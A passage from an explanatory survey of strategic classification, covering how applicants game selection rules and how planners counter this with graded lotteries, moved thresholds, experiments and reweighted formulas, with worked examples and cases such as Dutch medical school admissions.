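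*Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) studies a selection system that tells everyone it rejects how to improve. A change that would have been enough to get one applicant selected may not be enough when the others make it too. In the paper's model, the people selected first also determine which features the others have to improve, so early advantages persist.

### Cheaper faking at other people's expense

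Suppose again that half the participants pay 8 per unit of faking instead of 4. The places fill exactly at a cutoff of 0.7875, which was also the best cutoff for the planner with unlimited prizes. Participants who pay 4 win with a natural score of at least 0.5375, while those who pay 8 need at least 0.6625, so the first group takes about 58% of the places. About 3% of the population win without deserving to, and they displace the same number of deserving people.

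The planner's surplus hardly changes, staying at about 0.078, but the number of rivals who can easily misreport their features matters a great deal to participants.

| Who pays 4 per unit (the rest pay 8) | Cutoff | Average payoff of those who pay 4 | Average payoff of those who pay 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.725 | – | 0.3375 |
| Half the participants | 0.7875 | 0.3375 | 0.275 |
| Everybody | 0.85 | 0.275 | – |

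When half the participants learn to fake more easily, they win more places but have to reach a higher cutoff, and on average they gain nothing. The other half lose 0.0625 each. If the other half then catch up, they gain nothing either, and the first half lose 0.0625 each. The benefit of winning more places and the burden of the higher cutoff cancel exactly only because each group is half the population. A smaller group that learned to fake more easily would gain on average, and a larger one would lose. Any one person always gains by learning to fake more easily, so it is hard to stop people from competing to do so.

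This complicates the case for helping disadvantaged applicants compete, for instance with free test coaching. If the coaching makes faking equally easy for everybody, the right people win again, but total spending on faking rises from 0.094 to 0.125 and participants as a whole are worse off.

### Ranking with equal and unequal abilities

*Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) proves a general version of the result that the same people win. In its model, an applicant's score is their skill multiplied by a number that grows with their effort, and a school sets the chance of admission for each rank. If effort is equally hard for everyone, it does not change anyone's chance of admission, because a more skilled applicant needs less effort to reach any score that a less skilled one finds worth reaching.

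Applicants therefore work just hard enough to keep their position, which means reaching a score that people in the band below would not gain by matching. Liu and colleagues compare this to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. In the running example, the winning score is 0.85, the lowest score that people just under 0.6 would not gain by matching.

The school can reduce this pressure by admitting at random from a larger pool. Liu and colleagues first consider rules with two levels, under which everyone above a certain rank has the same chance of admission and everyone below it has none. Applicants are better off on average as the pool grows, and best off under a pure lottery. The school does best when it admits the highest-ranked applicants with certainty.

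With a third level, however, the school can sometimes do better than guaranteeing places to the top applicants. If a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest, they work harder when only the very highest ranks are certain of admission. Liu and colleagues assume that the school values the higher scores that studying produces, so their results for the school do not carry over to pure faking.

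In the running example, where all the effort is wasted, a two-level lottery leaves the planner worse off. Suppose it gives everyone in the top half of the ranking an 80% chance of a place. Participants then fake by up to 0.2 instead of 0.25, and their total payoff rises from 0.275 to 0.32. But the surplus falls from 0.08 to 0.06, because people between 0.5 and 0.6 now receive a fifth of the places.

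Sahoo and Wager object that it is a "very strong" assumption that all applicants are equally able to raise their scores, since richer students can pay for tutors. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption in the last part of their paper, where the same effort raises scores more in a favoured group. The favoured group then gets more than its share of places, and its members need less effort to win them. Making admission more random reduces the difference in payoffs between equally skilled applicants from the two groups, if they are skilled enough to win a place in either. A pure lottery gives the disadvantaged group more places than any two-level rule.

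The running example shows a similar effect. When half the participants pay 8 per unit, they receive 42% of the places under strict ranking, 45% when everyone in the top half of the ranking has an 80% chance of a place, and 50% under the graded lottery from 0.475 to 0.725, where no one gains by faking.

### Where to randomise

Li and Qiu look for the best rule when the planner cares about both who gets the places and what participants go through to get them. A participant with natural score θ who reports s pays η(s − θ)⁺, which means η per unit of exaggeration and nothing for understatement. In the running example, η is 4. The planner maximises

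α × (total natural score of the recipients) + (1 − α) × (participants' total payoff),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Li and Qiu call the first total *matching efficiency*.

Let Q(θ) be a participant's chance of a place and U(θ) their expected payoff after faking costs. Any workable rule has to satisfy three conditions:

- U is never greater than Q, because faking costs can only reduce a payoff.
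- U rises by at most η per unit of natural score. If it rose faster, people would imitate those above them.
- Wherever people fake, U rises by exactly η per unit, because someone with a slightly higher natural score can send the same report for that much less.

Li and Qiu prove that the best rule divides the range of natural scores into intervals of three kinds. In a *no-tension* interval, the planner allocates strictly by rank and people report honestly because their chances rise by less than η per unit. In a *no-effort* interval, strict ranking would make people fake, so the planner randomises just enough that chances rise by η per unit and nobody fakes. In an *efficient* interval, the planner allocates strictly by rank and accepts the faking.

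In any interval, the planner should either randomise in a way that stops faking completely or keep the strict ranking. Randomising that only reduces faking there is never best.

All three kinds appear in the running example if participants' payoffs count for one-fiftieth as much as matching efficiency:

| Natural score | Kind of interval | Chance of a place | Faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.52 | No-tension | 0 | None |
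| 0.52 to 0.62 | No-effort | Rises from 0 to 40% | None |
| 0.62 to 0.77 | Efficient | 100% | Everyone reports 0.77 |
| Above 0.77 | No-tension | 100% | None |

The no-effort interval widens as the planner gives more weight to participants' payoffs. Once those payoffs count for at least one-eighth as much as matching efficiency, the best rule is the full graded lottery from 0.475 to 0.725. Increasing the weight further doesn't change the rule, because the lottery already uses all the places.

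| Rule, with places for 40% | Spent on faking | Participants' total payoff | Allocative surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.08 |
| Top 50% have an 80% chance | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Top 33.75% are certain, next 12.5% have a 50% chance | 0.0625 | 0.3375 | 0.078 |
| Short graded lottery, 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.045 | 0.355 | 0.0795 |
| Full graded lottery, 0.475 to 0.725 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0774 |
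| Pure lottery | 0 | 0.4 | −0.04 |

The short graded lottery is better than both step-shaped lotteries for the planner and for participants. The step-shaped lotteries lose some surplus by randomising, yet participants still fake their features to get into the draw. The short graded lottery loses less than 1% of the surplus and removes almost two-thirds of the faking.

#### Why people above the lottery gain

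Someone with a natural score of 0.75 wins for certain under both strict ranking and the short lottery. Under strict ranking, they have to report 0.85, which costs 0.4. Under the short lottery, a report of 0.77 is enough and costs 0.08.

The difference arises because the score a participant needs depends on how far people with lower natural scores would fake to overtake them. Under strict ranking, someone just below 0.6 has no chance without faking. A place is worth 1 to them, enough to justify faking by up to 0.25, so the winning report has to be 0.25 above their natural score. Under the short lottery, someone just below 0.62 already has a 40% chance without faking. A guaranteed place is worth only 0.6 more to them, enough to justify faking by 0.15. The benefit reaches everyone with a natural score up to 0.85, although nobody above 0.62 takes part in the draw.

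### One prize or many

Where it is best to randomise depends on whether the number of places grows with the number of applicants. With one research grant and very many applicants, most people have almost no chance of winning and no reason to fake. Li and Qiu prove that the no-tension interval then expands to nearly the whole range of scores, so the best rule increasingly resembles a winner-takes-all contest.

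But a planner who simply runs a winner-takes-all contest still does worse by a proportion that does not shrink to zero, however many people apply. The reason is that the few applicants near the top fake heavily. Take evenly spread scores, a faking cost of 4 per unit and a single prize worth 1:

| Winner-takes-all contest | 100 applicants | 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Natural score above which people fake | 0.968 | 0.994 |
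| Average number of people who fake | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Average total spent on faking | 0.63 | 0.91 |

With 1,000 applicants, faking uses up nine-tenths of the prize's value. The planner could instead let the chance of winning rise gradually, from zero at a score of about 0.978 to 9% at the top score. Nobody would fake, and the winner's average natural score would fall only from 0.999 to 0.993. Models that treat applicants as a continuous mass can fail to capture this, because the people who fake are a vanishingly small share of the population.

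College places and public housing are different, because the number of places is often a sizeable share of the number of applicants. With many applicants, strict ranking then comes close to a rule under which everyone's chance of a place jumps at a single cutoff, as in the running example. Li and Qiu show that in a large enough population the planner should randomise around that cutoff, and that the width of the lottery does not shrink to zero as more people apply.

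They compare this to Director's law, the claim that public programmes mostly benefit the middle classes. The resemblance is loose, since the "middle" here means applicants who score near the cutoff, whatever their income. If only 5% of applicants can win, the middle is close to the 95th percentile of scores.

### Lotteries within bands of exam ranks

In many countries, students compete for colleges of different quality, and almost everyone gets a place somewhere. *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* (Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues, 2025) studies a reform that gives the same score to everyone within a band of exam ranks and uses a lottery to divide the seats that group would have won.

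Students near the bottom of the band get a better seat on average. Those near the top get a worse one, but no longer have to work to stay ahead of others in the band. Krishna and colleagues prove that the reform leaves nobody worse off if it does not hurt the student at the top of the band. Students above the band then benefit at least as much as that student, because those just below them have less to gain by overtaking them. The top student is most likely to gain when the band contains relatively many able students, since they would otherwise compete hardest for its best seats.

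Using data on Turkish college admissions, Krishna and colleagues estimate that placing the lowest-scoring 63% of applicants in one such band would raise applicants' expected utility before the draw by about 32%. Some would still be disappointed with the seat they got. In a laboratory experiment based on the estimates, subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicts.

The model assumes that students agree on which colleges are best, control their exam scores exactly and gain nothing else from preparing. Cramming for a test fits the last assumption much better than ordinary schoolwork does. The Turkish figure comes from simulating the reform with estimated abilities, because no government had tried the reform on these students.

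### Other ways faking affects other participants

Taking somebody's place is not the only harm that one participant's faking can do to another. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, subtract a further term from each participant's payoff, which depends on what the others report. (An externality is an effect of one person's action on somebody else.) They give two main examples:

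- *Audit risk.* If one student falsely claims to be top of the class, a university may not notice. If ten do, it will probably investigate. This harms only those who fake.
- *Congestion.* Some countries favour immigrants who promise to settle in thinly populated areas. When many applicants move there to qualify, rents rise for all newcomers, including those who meant to stay.

Hossain and colleagues prove that when any two participants harm each other equally, a single function of everyone's reports, called a potential, rises whenever one participant changes their report to their own advantage, by exactly the amount they gain. If faking costs rise with the square of the distance between true and reported features, and the harms are convex, the potential has a single peak, which is the only equilibrium and can be computed efficiently. The planner can therefore predict how participants will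 respond to a given rule. Hossain and colleagues also show that the planner can learn a good rule from a limited sample, even when the number of participants varies.

Participants as a group would usually prefer less faking than occurs in equilibrium. This is because the potential counts the harm between each pair once, but both members of the pair suffer it.

Hossain and colleagues assume that a participant's classification depends only on their own report, which leaves out competition for places. When other people fake more, the risk of an audit gives a participant a reason to fake less, but the rising cutoff can force an honest participant to start faking. A school that has limited seats and checks suspicious applications creates both pressures. Assuming that participants harm each other equally also does not fit a case where a strong applicant displaces a weak one.

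### Are lotteries unfair to the better qualified?

Under the full graded lottery, someone at 0.7 who loses the draw can object that a less qualified person got the place. They can also say that strict ranking would have been better for them, since they would have won a place and had a net benefit of 0.4 after accounting for the faking.

The usual reply is that the same person had a 90% chance before the draw without having to fake, and that the lottery lowers nobody's expected payoff. This answers the complaint if fairness is judged by people's chances rather than their results, but the model does not determine which standard is right.

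A stronger reply is that strict ranking also passes over better-qualified people when faking costs differ. In the two-group example, strict ranking gives no chance to a person with a qualification of 0.65 and a faking cost of 8 per unit, but guarantees a place to someone with a qualification of 0.54 and a cost of 4 per unit. The graded lottery gives the first person a 70% chance and the second 26%.

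Admission to Dutch medical schools became a test of how much unfairness of this kind the public would accept. According to ten Cate's *Rationales for a Lottery Among the Qualified to Select Medical Trainees*, the government introduced a national lottery in 1972, later weighted so that applicants with outstanding school grades had three times the chance of those who had just passed. Schools and the public were mostly satisfied until 1996. According to Tes' *Lottery costs top medical student university place*, a 17-year-old with an average of 9.6 out of 10 lost that year's draw, in which 6,072 applicants competed for 1,750 places.

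The outcry led the government to phase out the lottery. This is an example of the commitment problem discussed earlier, since everyone could see from an honest grade that the rejected applicant deserved a place. But admission chances also depended much less on grades in the Dutch lottery than in the graded lottery of the running example, which guarantees a place to people well above the threshold. The Netherlands later moved closer to that design by admitting everyone with an average of 8 or more and drawing lots among the rest.

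The case for a lottery is strongest when small differences in score are poor predictors of who will do well. *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* (Wouters, Croiset and colleagues, 2018) reports a calculation that replacing the lottery with selection would raise the share of successful students from 81.3% to 83.1%, or about six more students at each medical school. Applicants had already passed demanding school examinations, so most would have succeeded anyway. Those with the highest grades consistently did best, which supports guaranteeing them places but not ranking everyone else precisely.

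Applicants can also prepare more for selection than for a lottery. *Investigating the support for equitable admissions policies in health professions education* reports that inequality of opportunity rose as the Netherlands moved from lotteries to selection. Under full selection, the odds of admission for applicants from the richest tenth of households were 1.28 times those of other applicants. Coaching may explain part of this gap, but the figure does not separate the effect of coaching from real differences in ability.

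The Dutch government has allowed lotteries again since 2023. Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* reports that three of the eight medical programmes now admit students entirely by lottery, and that Utrecht fills 80% of its places this way. In Groningen, where officials said expensive preparation courses had distorted selection, higher grades no longer improve an applicant's chances. The lottery removes any reason to pay for such courses, but it also ignores grades, which best predicted how students would do.

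## Targeting people by how much a treatment helps them

Grades helped Dutch universities predict which medical students would do well. Many planners instead need to know how much difference a good makes to the person who receives it. For example, a shop gains nothing by sending a discount to a loyal customer who would have paid full price.

Housing for homeless people in Los Angeles raises the same issue. Agencies there have used a survey that scores applicants' vulnerability from 0 to 17 based on their own answers. Its designers recommended permanent housing with support for people who scored 8 or more. In *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023) point out that the score's weights and cutoffs weren't based on data about what housing achieved. They use past records to estimate how each kind of housing affects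 a person's chance of leaving homelessness, then match people to housing by those estimates and by how scarce each kind is. They calculate that this would improve the rate of exits from homelessness by 5.16%, with about 500 more people leaving homelessness each year.

The calculation takes the survey answers as given. If applicants learned which answers led to housing, some would probably answer differently, and the estimates would no longer describe the people who gave each answer.

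### Effects and predictions

Statisticians give each person two *potential outcomes*: Y(1) if they receive the treatment and Y(0) if they don't. "Treatment" here means whatever the planner hands out. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the person's treatment effect. Nobody can observe it directly, because each person either gets the treatment or does not. The planner can at best estimate the average effect among people with the same features x, called the *conditional average treatment effect*:

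τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Let δ(x) be the chance of treatment for someone with features x, and f(x) the share of people who have those features. Compared with treating nobody, the planner gains

Σ f(x) δ(x) τ(x),

summed over all possible x. If features are fixed, the planner can choose each δ(x) separately, and the gain from people with features x is proportional to it. The best rule therefore treats everyone for whom τ(x) is positive and nobody for whom it is negative. A lottery would only give up part of a gain or accept part of a loss. In the running example, a participant's effect is their natural score minus 0.6, and this rule is the naive cutoff.

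### How the rule changes the effect

In *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*, Munro (2020) lets participants choose their features after they see the rule. The share of people who report x, f(x, δ), and the average treatment effect among them, τ(x, δ), then depend on the whole rule δ. The planner's gain is now Σ f(x, δ) δ(x) τ(x, δ), which is no longer linear in δ because raising the chance of treatment at x also changes who reports x.

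Suppose the planner raises δ(x) slightly. Munro shows that the gain changes at the rate

f(x, δ) τ(x, δ) + s(x, δ).

The first term comes from people who already report x and now receive the treatment more often. It is the only term when features are fixed. The second term comes from people who change their report because of the increase. When someone switches from z to x, their chance of treatment changes by δ(x) − δ(z), and the planner gains that change multiplied by the person's treatment effect. Summing this over everyone who switches gives s(x, δ).

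Under the best rule, no small change can help. At each x, one of these must therefore hold:

- Nobody at x gets the treatment, and the sum of the two terms is zero or negative.
- Everybody at x gets it, and the sum is zero or positive.
- People at x face a lottery, and the sum is exactly zero.

A lottery can thus be optimal even at a report where the average effect is clearly positive, if s(x, δ) is negative enough to cancel it. The condition is necessary for optimality but not sufficient, so a rule can satisfy it and still do worse than a very different rule.

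Munro's condition requires only that the mix of people who make each report changes smoothly with the rule. Munro does not assume a particular cost function or that people respond rationally, so participants may be risk-averse, misunderstand the rule or ignore it. The condition would fail if, for example, everybody ignored a chance of treatment until it passed 50% and then responded at once.

The condition is easiest to understand when participants can report only A or B and the treatment goes mainly to those who report A. Raising the chance of treatment at A then leads some people to switch their report from B to A. If the treatment helps these people, s is positive at A and the planner has no reason to limit treatment there, so a cutoff (treat everyone at A and nobody at B) remains best in Munro's examples. If the treatment harms them, s is negative, and the planner should use a lottery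 at A if that harm outweighs the benefit to those already reporting A. To judge whether a cutoff is enough, a planner should therefore find out who would change their report to get the treatment and how it would affect them.

### Coupons and upgrades

In Munro's main example, a shop earns $10 on a product, or $5 if the customer has a half-price coupon. Half the customers are always-buyers, who would buy without a coupon, so giving them one loses the shop $5. The other half are reluctant buyers, who never buy without a coupon and buy with 75% probability if they have one, so giving them one earns the shop $3.75 on average. If the shop sent coupons to the people most likely to buy after getting one, it would choose the always-buyers.

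The shop can't tell the two types of customer apart, but it can see whether a customer has left the product in an online shopping cart for more than a few minutes. Reluctant buyers always do. Always-buyers would normally pay at once, but they can wait in the hope of a coupon. Each would pay some amount between $0 and $10 to avoid waiting, with the amounts spread evenly over that range, and a coupon saves them $5. If waiting guarantees a coupon, half of them will therefore wait.

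| Who gets a coupon | Always-buyers who wait | Average effect among customers who wait | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $3.75 | $5.00 |
| A random half of all customers | 0% | $3.75 | $4.69 |
| Everyone who waits | 50% | $0.83 | $5.63 |
| 75% of those who wait | 37.5% | $1.36 | $5.70 |

The last rule is the best one. When everyone who waits gets a coupon, three-quarters of all customers wait, and the first term of the condition is 0.75 × $0.83, or about $0.63. But a higher chance of a coupon also attracts more always-buyers, at a rate of a quarter of all customers per unit of probability. Each of them costs the shop $5, so the second term is −$1.25. The sum is negative, so the shop should lower the chance. At a 75% chance, the terms are about $0.94 and −$0.94, and they cancel.

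The shop must be able to commit to this rule. A coupon still earns an average of $1.36 on each customer who waits, so the shop will want to send one to the remaining quarter too. If customers expect that, more always-buyers will wait.

The lottery is worse for customers than the cutoff. On Munro's assumptions, their average payoff falls from $2.50 to about $1.76 (his table has $1.875), while the shop gains less than 8 cents per customer. Reluctant buyers bear most of this loss, because a quarter of them no longer get a coupon. The graded lottery discussed earlier made participants better off than a cutoff did, but that cutoff forced deserving people to fake.

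Munro cites some evidence that customers behave like this. An experiment by Dennis Zhang and colleagues on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba offered discounts to customers who had left a product in their cart for 24 hours, and customers began to leave more products in their carts. Munro suggests that giving the discount with 80% probability might have earned more, but nobody has tested this.

His second example has the same structure but the opposite answer. A firm earns $5 from each customer and can offer an upgrade. The offer annoys basic customers, reducing the profit on them to $1, but advanced customers buy the upgrade and bring in $10. The firm sees only who has completed a certification course. Basic customers never take the course, while half of the advanced customers take it anyway, and a guaranteed offer raises that to three-quarters. Everyone who responds to the rule is a customer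 the firm wants to reach. Profit under the cutoff is $6.88 per customer, compared with $6.25 if nobody responded. A lottery would weaken the incentive to take the course.

### When the planner can move the threshold instead

The feature in the coupon example has only two values, so the shop can't ask for a stricter signal than a product left in the cart, as it could with a continuous feature. Munro also works out a version in which customers differ in how long they hesitate, and waiting becomes harder the further it is from their normal behaviour. He considers only rules in which the chance of a coupon follows a particular smooth curve. A rule close to a strict cutoff, designed as if behaviour were fixed, earns $5.72 per customer if customers don't respond to it and $5.49 if they do. The best curve rises more gradually and earns $5.55 when customers respond, although some always-buyers still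 change their behaviour.

Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, rules out lotteries and asks where to put the threshold. One example is a subsidised programme that helps people build a credit record. Applicants can look more suitable by becoming authorised users of somebody else's credit card, but this does not make the programme more useful to them. Participants may therefore fake their way into a treatment that harms them. Bong shows that faking changes the planner's total gain by exactly the sum of the treatment effects on those who get in only because they faked, so it can raise the gain as well as lower it.

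In Bong's main model, the treatment effect is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant for each group. The cost of faking is λd²/2, where d is the distance between true and reported features. The planner estimates effects from the reported features and treats everyone whose estimated effect is at least k. A participant can raise their apparent effect by up to

ρ = √(2/λ) × ‖β‖,

where ‖β‖ is the length of the vector of weights. Everyone with a true effect above k − ρ then gets the treatment. If faking costs are the same for all, setting k equal to ρ treats exactly the people who benefit. This is the moved cutoff from the running example, with effects in place of natural scores.

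If groups differ in ρ, the best common threshold depends on what the planner wants. Bong simulated three groups that made up 60%, 25% and 15% of the population, with ρ values of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35. The planner knew the faking costs but had to estimate the treatment effects from data on 6,000 people.

| Planner's aim | Threshold k | Average gain | Lost by treating people it harms | Lost by missing people it helps | Average loss in worst-off group |
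|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ignores faking) | 0 | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.168 |
| Highest total gain | 0.773 | 0.285 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| No harmful treatment | 0.901 | 0.283 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| Smallest loss in worst-off group | 0.625 | 0.277 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Separate threshold for each group | – | 0.297 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

Avoiding harm causes very little total loss, but most of that loss falls on the people who find faking hardest. With a threshold of 0.90, members of the third group need a true effect of at least 0.55 to receive the treatment, while members of the first need only a positive one. Setting a separate threshold for each group would avoid this disparity.

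A planner can also use different features for different purposes. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), a paper on choosing treatments, mentions that features people can easily manipulate may be unsuitable for allocation even when researchers recorded them carefully in the original study.

### Why an ordinary A/B test is not enough

The usual way to estimate treatment effects is an A/B test, which treats a random selection of people regardless of their features, so nobody has a reason to change a feature. In the coupon example, the test would correctly find an effect of $3.75 for customers who wait and −$5 for those who don't. The shop would expect a profit of $6.88 per customer from sending coupons to everyone who waits, but it would get $5.63. The test measures τ(x, δ) under a rule the shop doesn't plan to use, and it doesn't measure how many people would switch.

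To learn that, the planner has to vary the rule itself. Testing two targeting rules on random halves of the same population is difficult, because people take time to work out a rule and learn about it from each other. Munro therefore proposes trying one rule at a time on everybody:

1. Announce a rule, wait until people have adjusted to it, and record the average outcome.
2. Update an estimate of the average outcome for every possible rule, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. Rules similar to those already tried get similar estimates.
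3. Next, try the rule that looks best on an optimistic reading of its estimate. Such a rule either seems good already or is still very uncertain.

This is a form of Bayesian optimisation, and it needs no model of why people respond as they do. If the true outcomes vary smoothly enough with the rule, the average shortfall from the best rule after T periods shrinks roughly in proportion to √((log T)^(d+1)/T), where d is the number of possible reports. This guarantee is useful with two possible reports, but ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024, which makes it too weak to be useful over any number of periods a planner could wait.

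#### The maths question

Munro used an online survey to test whether a reward weakens a signal. The survey ran on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. It asked people how much they liked maths and then invited them to solve 2x² − 5x = 3. In the first wave, the 316 respondents got nothing extra for solving the equation. In the second, another 316 were offered a $1 bonus, ten times the basic payment, for a correct answer.

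| Share who answered correctly | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 41% | 60% |
| People who like maths | 56% | 72% |
| People who don't | 29% | 48% |

The bonus clearly changed behaviour. Munro adds that it had a larger effect on people who dislike maths, but the difference is only 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.6 points (calculated from his figures). That is too imprecise to show whether the two groups responded differently. Answering correctly also takes real work, so the result is evidence that people respond to incentives but provides little evidence about faking.

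Munro then used the results to simulate a treatment worth +5 to the planner for someone who likes maths and −6 for someone who does not. The best rule in the fitted model gives the treatment to 66% of those who answer correctly and to nobody else. Given the form of the model, this implies that treating everyone who answers correctly would achieve about 73% of the best possible gain. Both figures depend on the invented effects and on cost estimates with very wide margins of error.

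In the simulation, the search method had no access to the fitted model. There were 2,000 new participants in each of 500 periods, and the method's average shortfall fell quickly towards zero. This is encouraging for a website that can change its rule every week, but 500 periods would still take the website almost ten years, and would take 500 years for a school that admits students once a year.

### When the treatment is also scarce

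Sahoo and Wager add a capacity constraint in the model described earlier, where a college's applicants respond to last year's cutoff. The college scores applicants by a weighted sum of their features, using the same weights every year. Applicants can't fully control their features, so each feature includes a random error.

In equilibrium, the cutoff stays the same from year to year. Sahoo and Wager first study a *mean-field* version, with so many applicants that individual luck averages out. They then show that with a finite number of applicants, the cutoff keeps fluctuating around the mean-field equilibrium, within a range that narrows as the number of applicants grows.

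The proof depends on the random error. Without it, an applicant keeps raising their score as the cutoff rises, then abruptly gives up when passing is no longer worth the effort. Because of these jumps, there may be no cutoff that reproduces itself. With enough random error, applicants reduce their effort gradually. If α measures how sharply the cost of changing features curves upwards, and admission is worth 1, a single equilibrium exists when the variance of the error exceeds about 0.24/α. When the variance is more than twice that, the yearly cutoffs also converge to the equilibrium. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They never hold for costs proportional to distance, as in the running example, because α is then zero.

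#### Learning from small nudges

The college wants weights that lead to good outcomes once the cutoff has settled. Changing a weight has two effects:

- At a given cutoff, it changes how applicants prepare and who passes. Sahoo and Wager call this the model gradient.
- It also moves the cutoff, which again changes how applicants prepare and who passes. This is the equilibrium gradient.

To estimate both effects, the college randomly raises or lowers each applicant's weights by a small amount and gives each applicant a small random bonus or penalty, which acts like a change in the cutoff. It tells applicants about these changes in advance. The changes average out to zero, so they hardly affect the overall cutoff. Applicants with a higher weight on maths differ only by chance from those with a lower one, so the college can estimate the first effect by comparing their outcomes. For the second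 effect, it uses the bonuses and penalties to estimate how a stricter cutoff would change outcomes. It then estimates how far new weights would move the cutoff, using the number of applicants close to the cutoff and how the share who pass varies with the random changes. The college adds the two effects, adjusts its weights in the direction that improves outcomes, waits for a new equilibrium and repeats the process.

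Sahoo and Wager tested this on records of 14,915 American students from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, which followed eighth-graders into early adulthood. They simulated a college that admitted 30% of applicants using four test scores and five average grades. They assumed that test scores were equally easy for everyone to raise, but that grades were harder to raise for students from poorer backgrounds. They compared their method with one that ignores strategic behaviour and another that accounts for it but ignores that the cutoff moves.

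| What the college values in those it admits | Ignores strategic behaviour | Ignores the moving cutoff | Accounts for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months enrolled in further education | 4.02 | 5.10 | 5.95 |
| Underlying test scores | 2.68 | 2.65 | 2.77 |
| Poorer background | 1.63 | 1.71 | 2.71 |

The figures are averages over all applicants, counting those rejected as zero, so 5.95 means nearly 20 months per student admitted. The full method did best in all three cases, though by less than 5% when the aim was underlying test scores. The two gradients were similar in size and often pointed in opposite directions, so a method that follows only the first can go wrong.

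The learned rules also depended heavily on the college's aim. When the aim was to increase months of enrolment, which were correlated with family background, the rule put a high weight on grades because richer students could raise them more easily. The college benefited from some students responding more than others, as Munro's firm did with its certification course. When the aim was to admit poorer students, the rule gave grades negative weights. A college could not realistically announce that it prefers bad grades. The model also assumes that lowering a grade is as hard as raising it, but students could easily get bad grades.

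This simulation tests the algorithm on realistic data, but it is only weak evidence about admissions. Sahoo and Wager assumed the costs, the amount of random error and the rule that students had originally responded to, then reduced the students to eight representative types. They also assumed that a rejected student contributes nothing, although a student rejected by one college may well enrol at another. The true effect of admission is therefore probably smaller than the simulated outcomes, and might be largest for different students.

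### What the planner has to be able to try

Both methods experiment on the people affected instead of relying on knowledge of how hard it is for people to fake their features. They need a stable population, short-sighted participants and considerable freedom to experiment.

| | Munro | Sahoo and Wager |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Similar people arrive each period and finish adjusting before the planner measures outcomes | Similar applicants arrive each year, and the weights stay fixed until the cutoff settles |
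| Foresight of participants | They consider only the current period | They react only to last year's cutoff |
| Experiments | Everyone faces a series of trial rules | Each applicant gets slightly different weights and a small bonus or penalty |

Munro acknowledges that seasonal changes would cause trouble for his method. If a shop tries one rule in November and another in January, it can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of Christmas. Trying different rules in different towns at the same time would help, as long as customers in one town don't learn from those in another.

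Assuming that people are short-sighted is reasonable for a customer who visits a shop once. But a regular customer might respond less while the shop is still experimenting, in order to get a more generous rule later. Families who prepare for admission over several years have good reason to forecast the cutoff instead of relying on last year's, and Sahoo and Wager expect that such forecasting would change how the cutoff moves.

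Experiments are hardest to run where the stakes are high. Few public universities could tell two applicants that their grades will be weighted differently. Tang and colleagues consider it unethical to deny housing to people in danger for the sake of an experiment, and add that a proper trial could take years, so they rely on historical records. Those records can show whom housing helped under the old rules, but not how applicants would answer the survey if the rules changed.

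## Reweighting, shrinking and dropping features

A planner that cannot experiment usually adjusts its existing formula. It can refit the formula to newer records, put less weight on features that people fake, or drop those features. Medicare pays private insurers more for patients with certain diagnoses. According to Kaur and colleagues, it removed malnutrition and angina from its formula for 2024 and gave diabetes with complications the same weight as diabetes without them.

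In Medicare, the score determines an amount of money rather than a yes-or-no decision. Scores can also set a credit limit or an interest rate. There is no cutoff to aim for in these cases, and every extra point is worth something, so everyone has a reason to fake a little. These cases need a different example from the one with prizes.

### Faking when every point pays

Suppose the planner wants to pay each participant an amount equal to their natural feature x. It sees only the reported feature, and pays β times the report plus a constant b. Raising the report by d brings a participant βd more and costs them d²/(2γ), where γ is their gaming ability. One more unit of faking adds β to the payment and d/γ to the cost, so the participant stops at

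d = βγ.

The natural feature does not appear in this formula, so two people with the same gaming ability fake by the same amount even if their natural features differ. Faking raises the payment by β × βγ = β²γ, so doubling the weight quadruples the overpayment.

If everybody has the same gaming ability, the planner can remove the overpayment by setting the intercept b to −β²γ. With a weight of 1, each participant then receives exactly x, so the planner makes no mistakes. Participants still spend γ/2 each on faking, and any who stopped would be worse off.

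The planner does make mistakes if gaming ability varies. Suppose half the participants can't fake and the other half have a gaming ability of 2, whatever their natural feature. Gaming ability then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Let x have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the weight is 1, the participants who can fake raise their reports by 2. The planner can subtract the average excess of 1 from everybody's allocation, but this leaves those who can fake with 1 too much and the rest with 1 too little. It can't correct this, because a report of 2 may come from someone at 2 who can't fake or from someone at 0 who can.

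For any weight β, with the best constant, the planner's average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too weakly to real differences between people. The second is the noise from unequal faking. At the naive weight of 1 the loss is 1, which is no better than ignoring the feature and paying everyone the average.

### Refitting the formula

Suppose the planner eventually learns what people should have received, and uses regression to find the weight on their reports that best predicts it. Reports made under a weight of β have variance 1 + β², and the regression gives a new weight of 1/(1 + β²). Starting from a weight of 1 and repeating this, the planner gets 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on. A high weight makes people fake a lot, so the reports become noisy and the next weight is low. People then fake less, which makes the reports less noisy and raises the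 weight again. The swings shrink until the weight settles at 0.682, with a loss of 0.318.

At this point refitting changes nothing. But if the planner had committed to the β that minimises (1 − β)² + β⁴, it would have picked 0.590, with a loss of 0.289. Frankel and Kartik, who use the same example, explain the difference by splitting the loss into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain if the planner made the best linear use of the reports. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using them in some other way.

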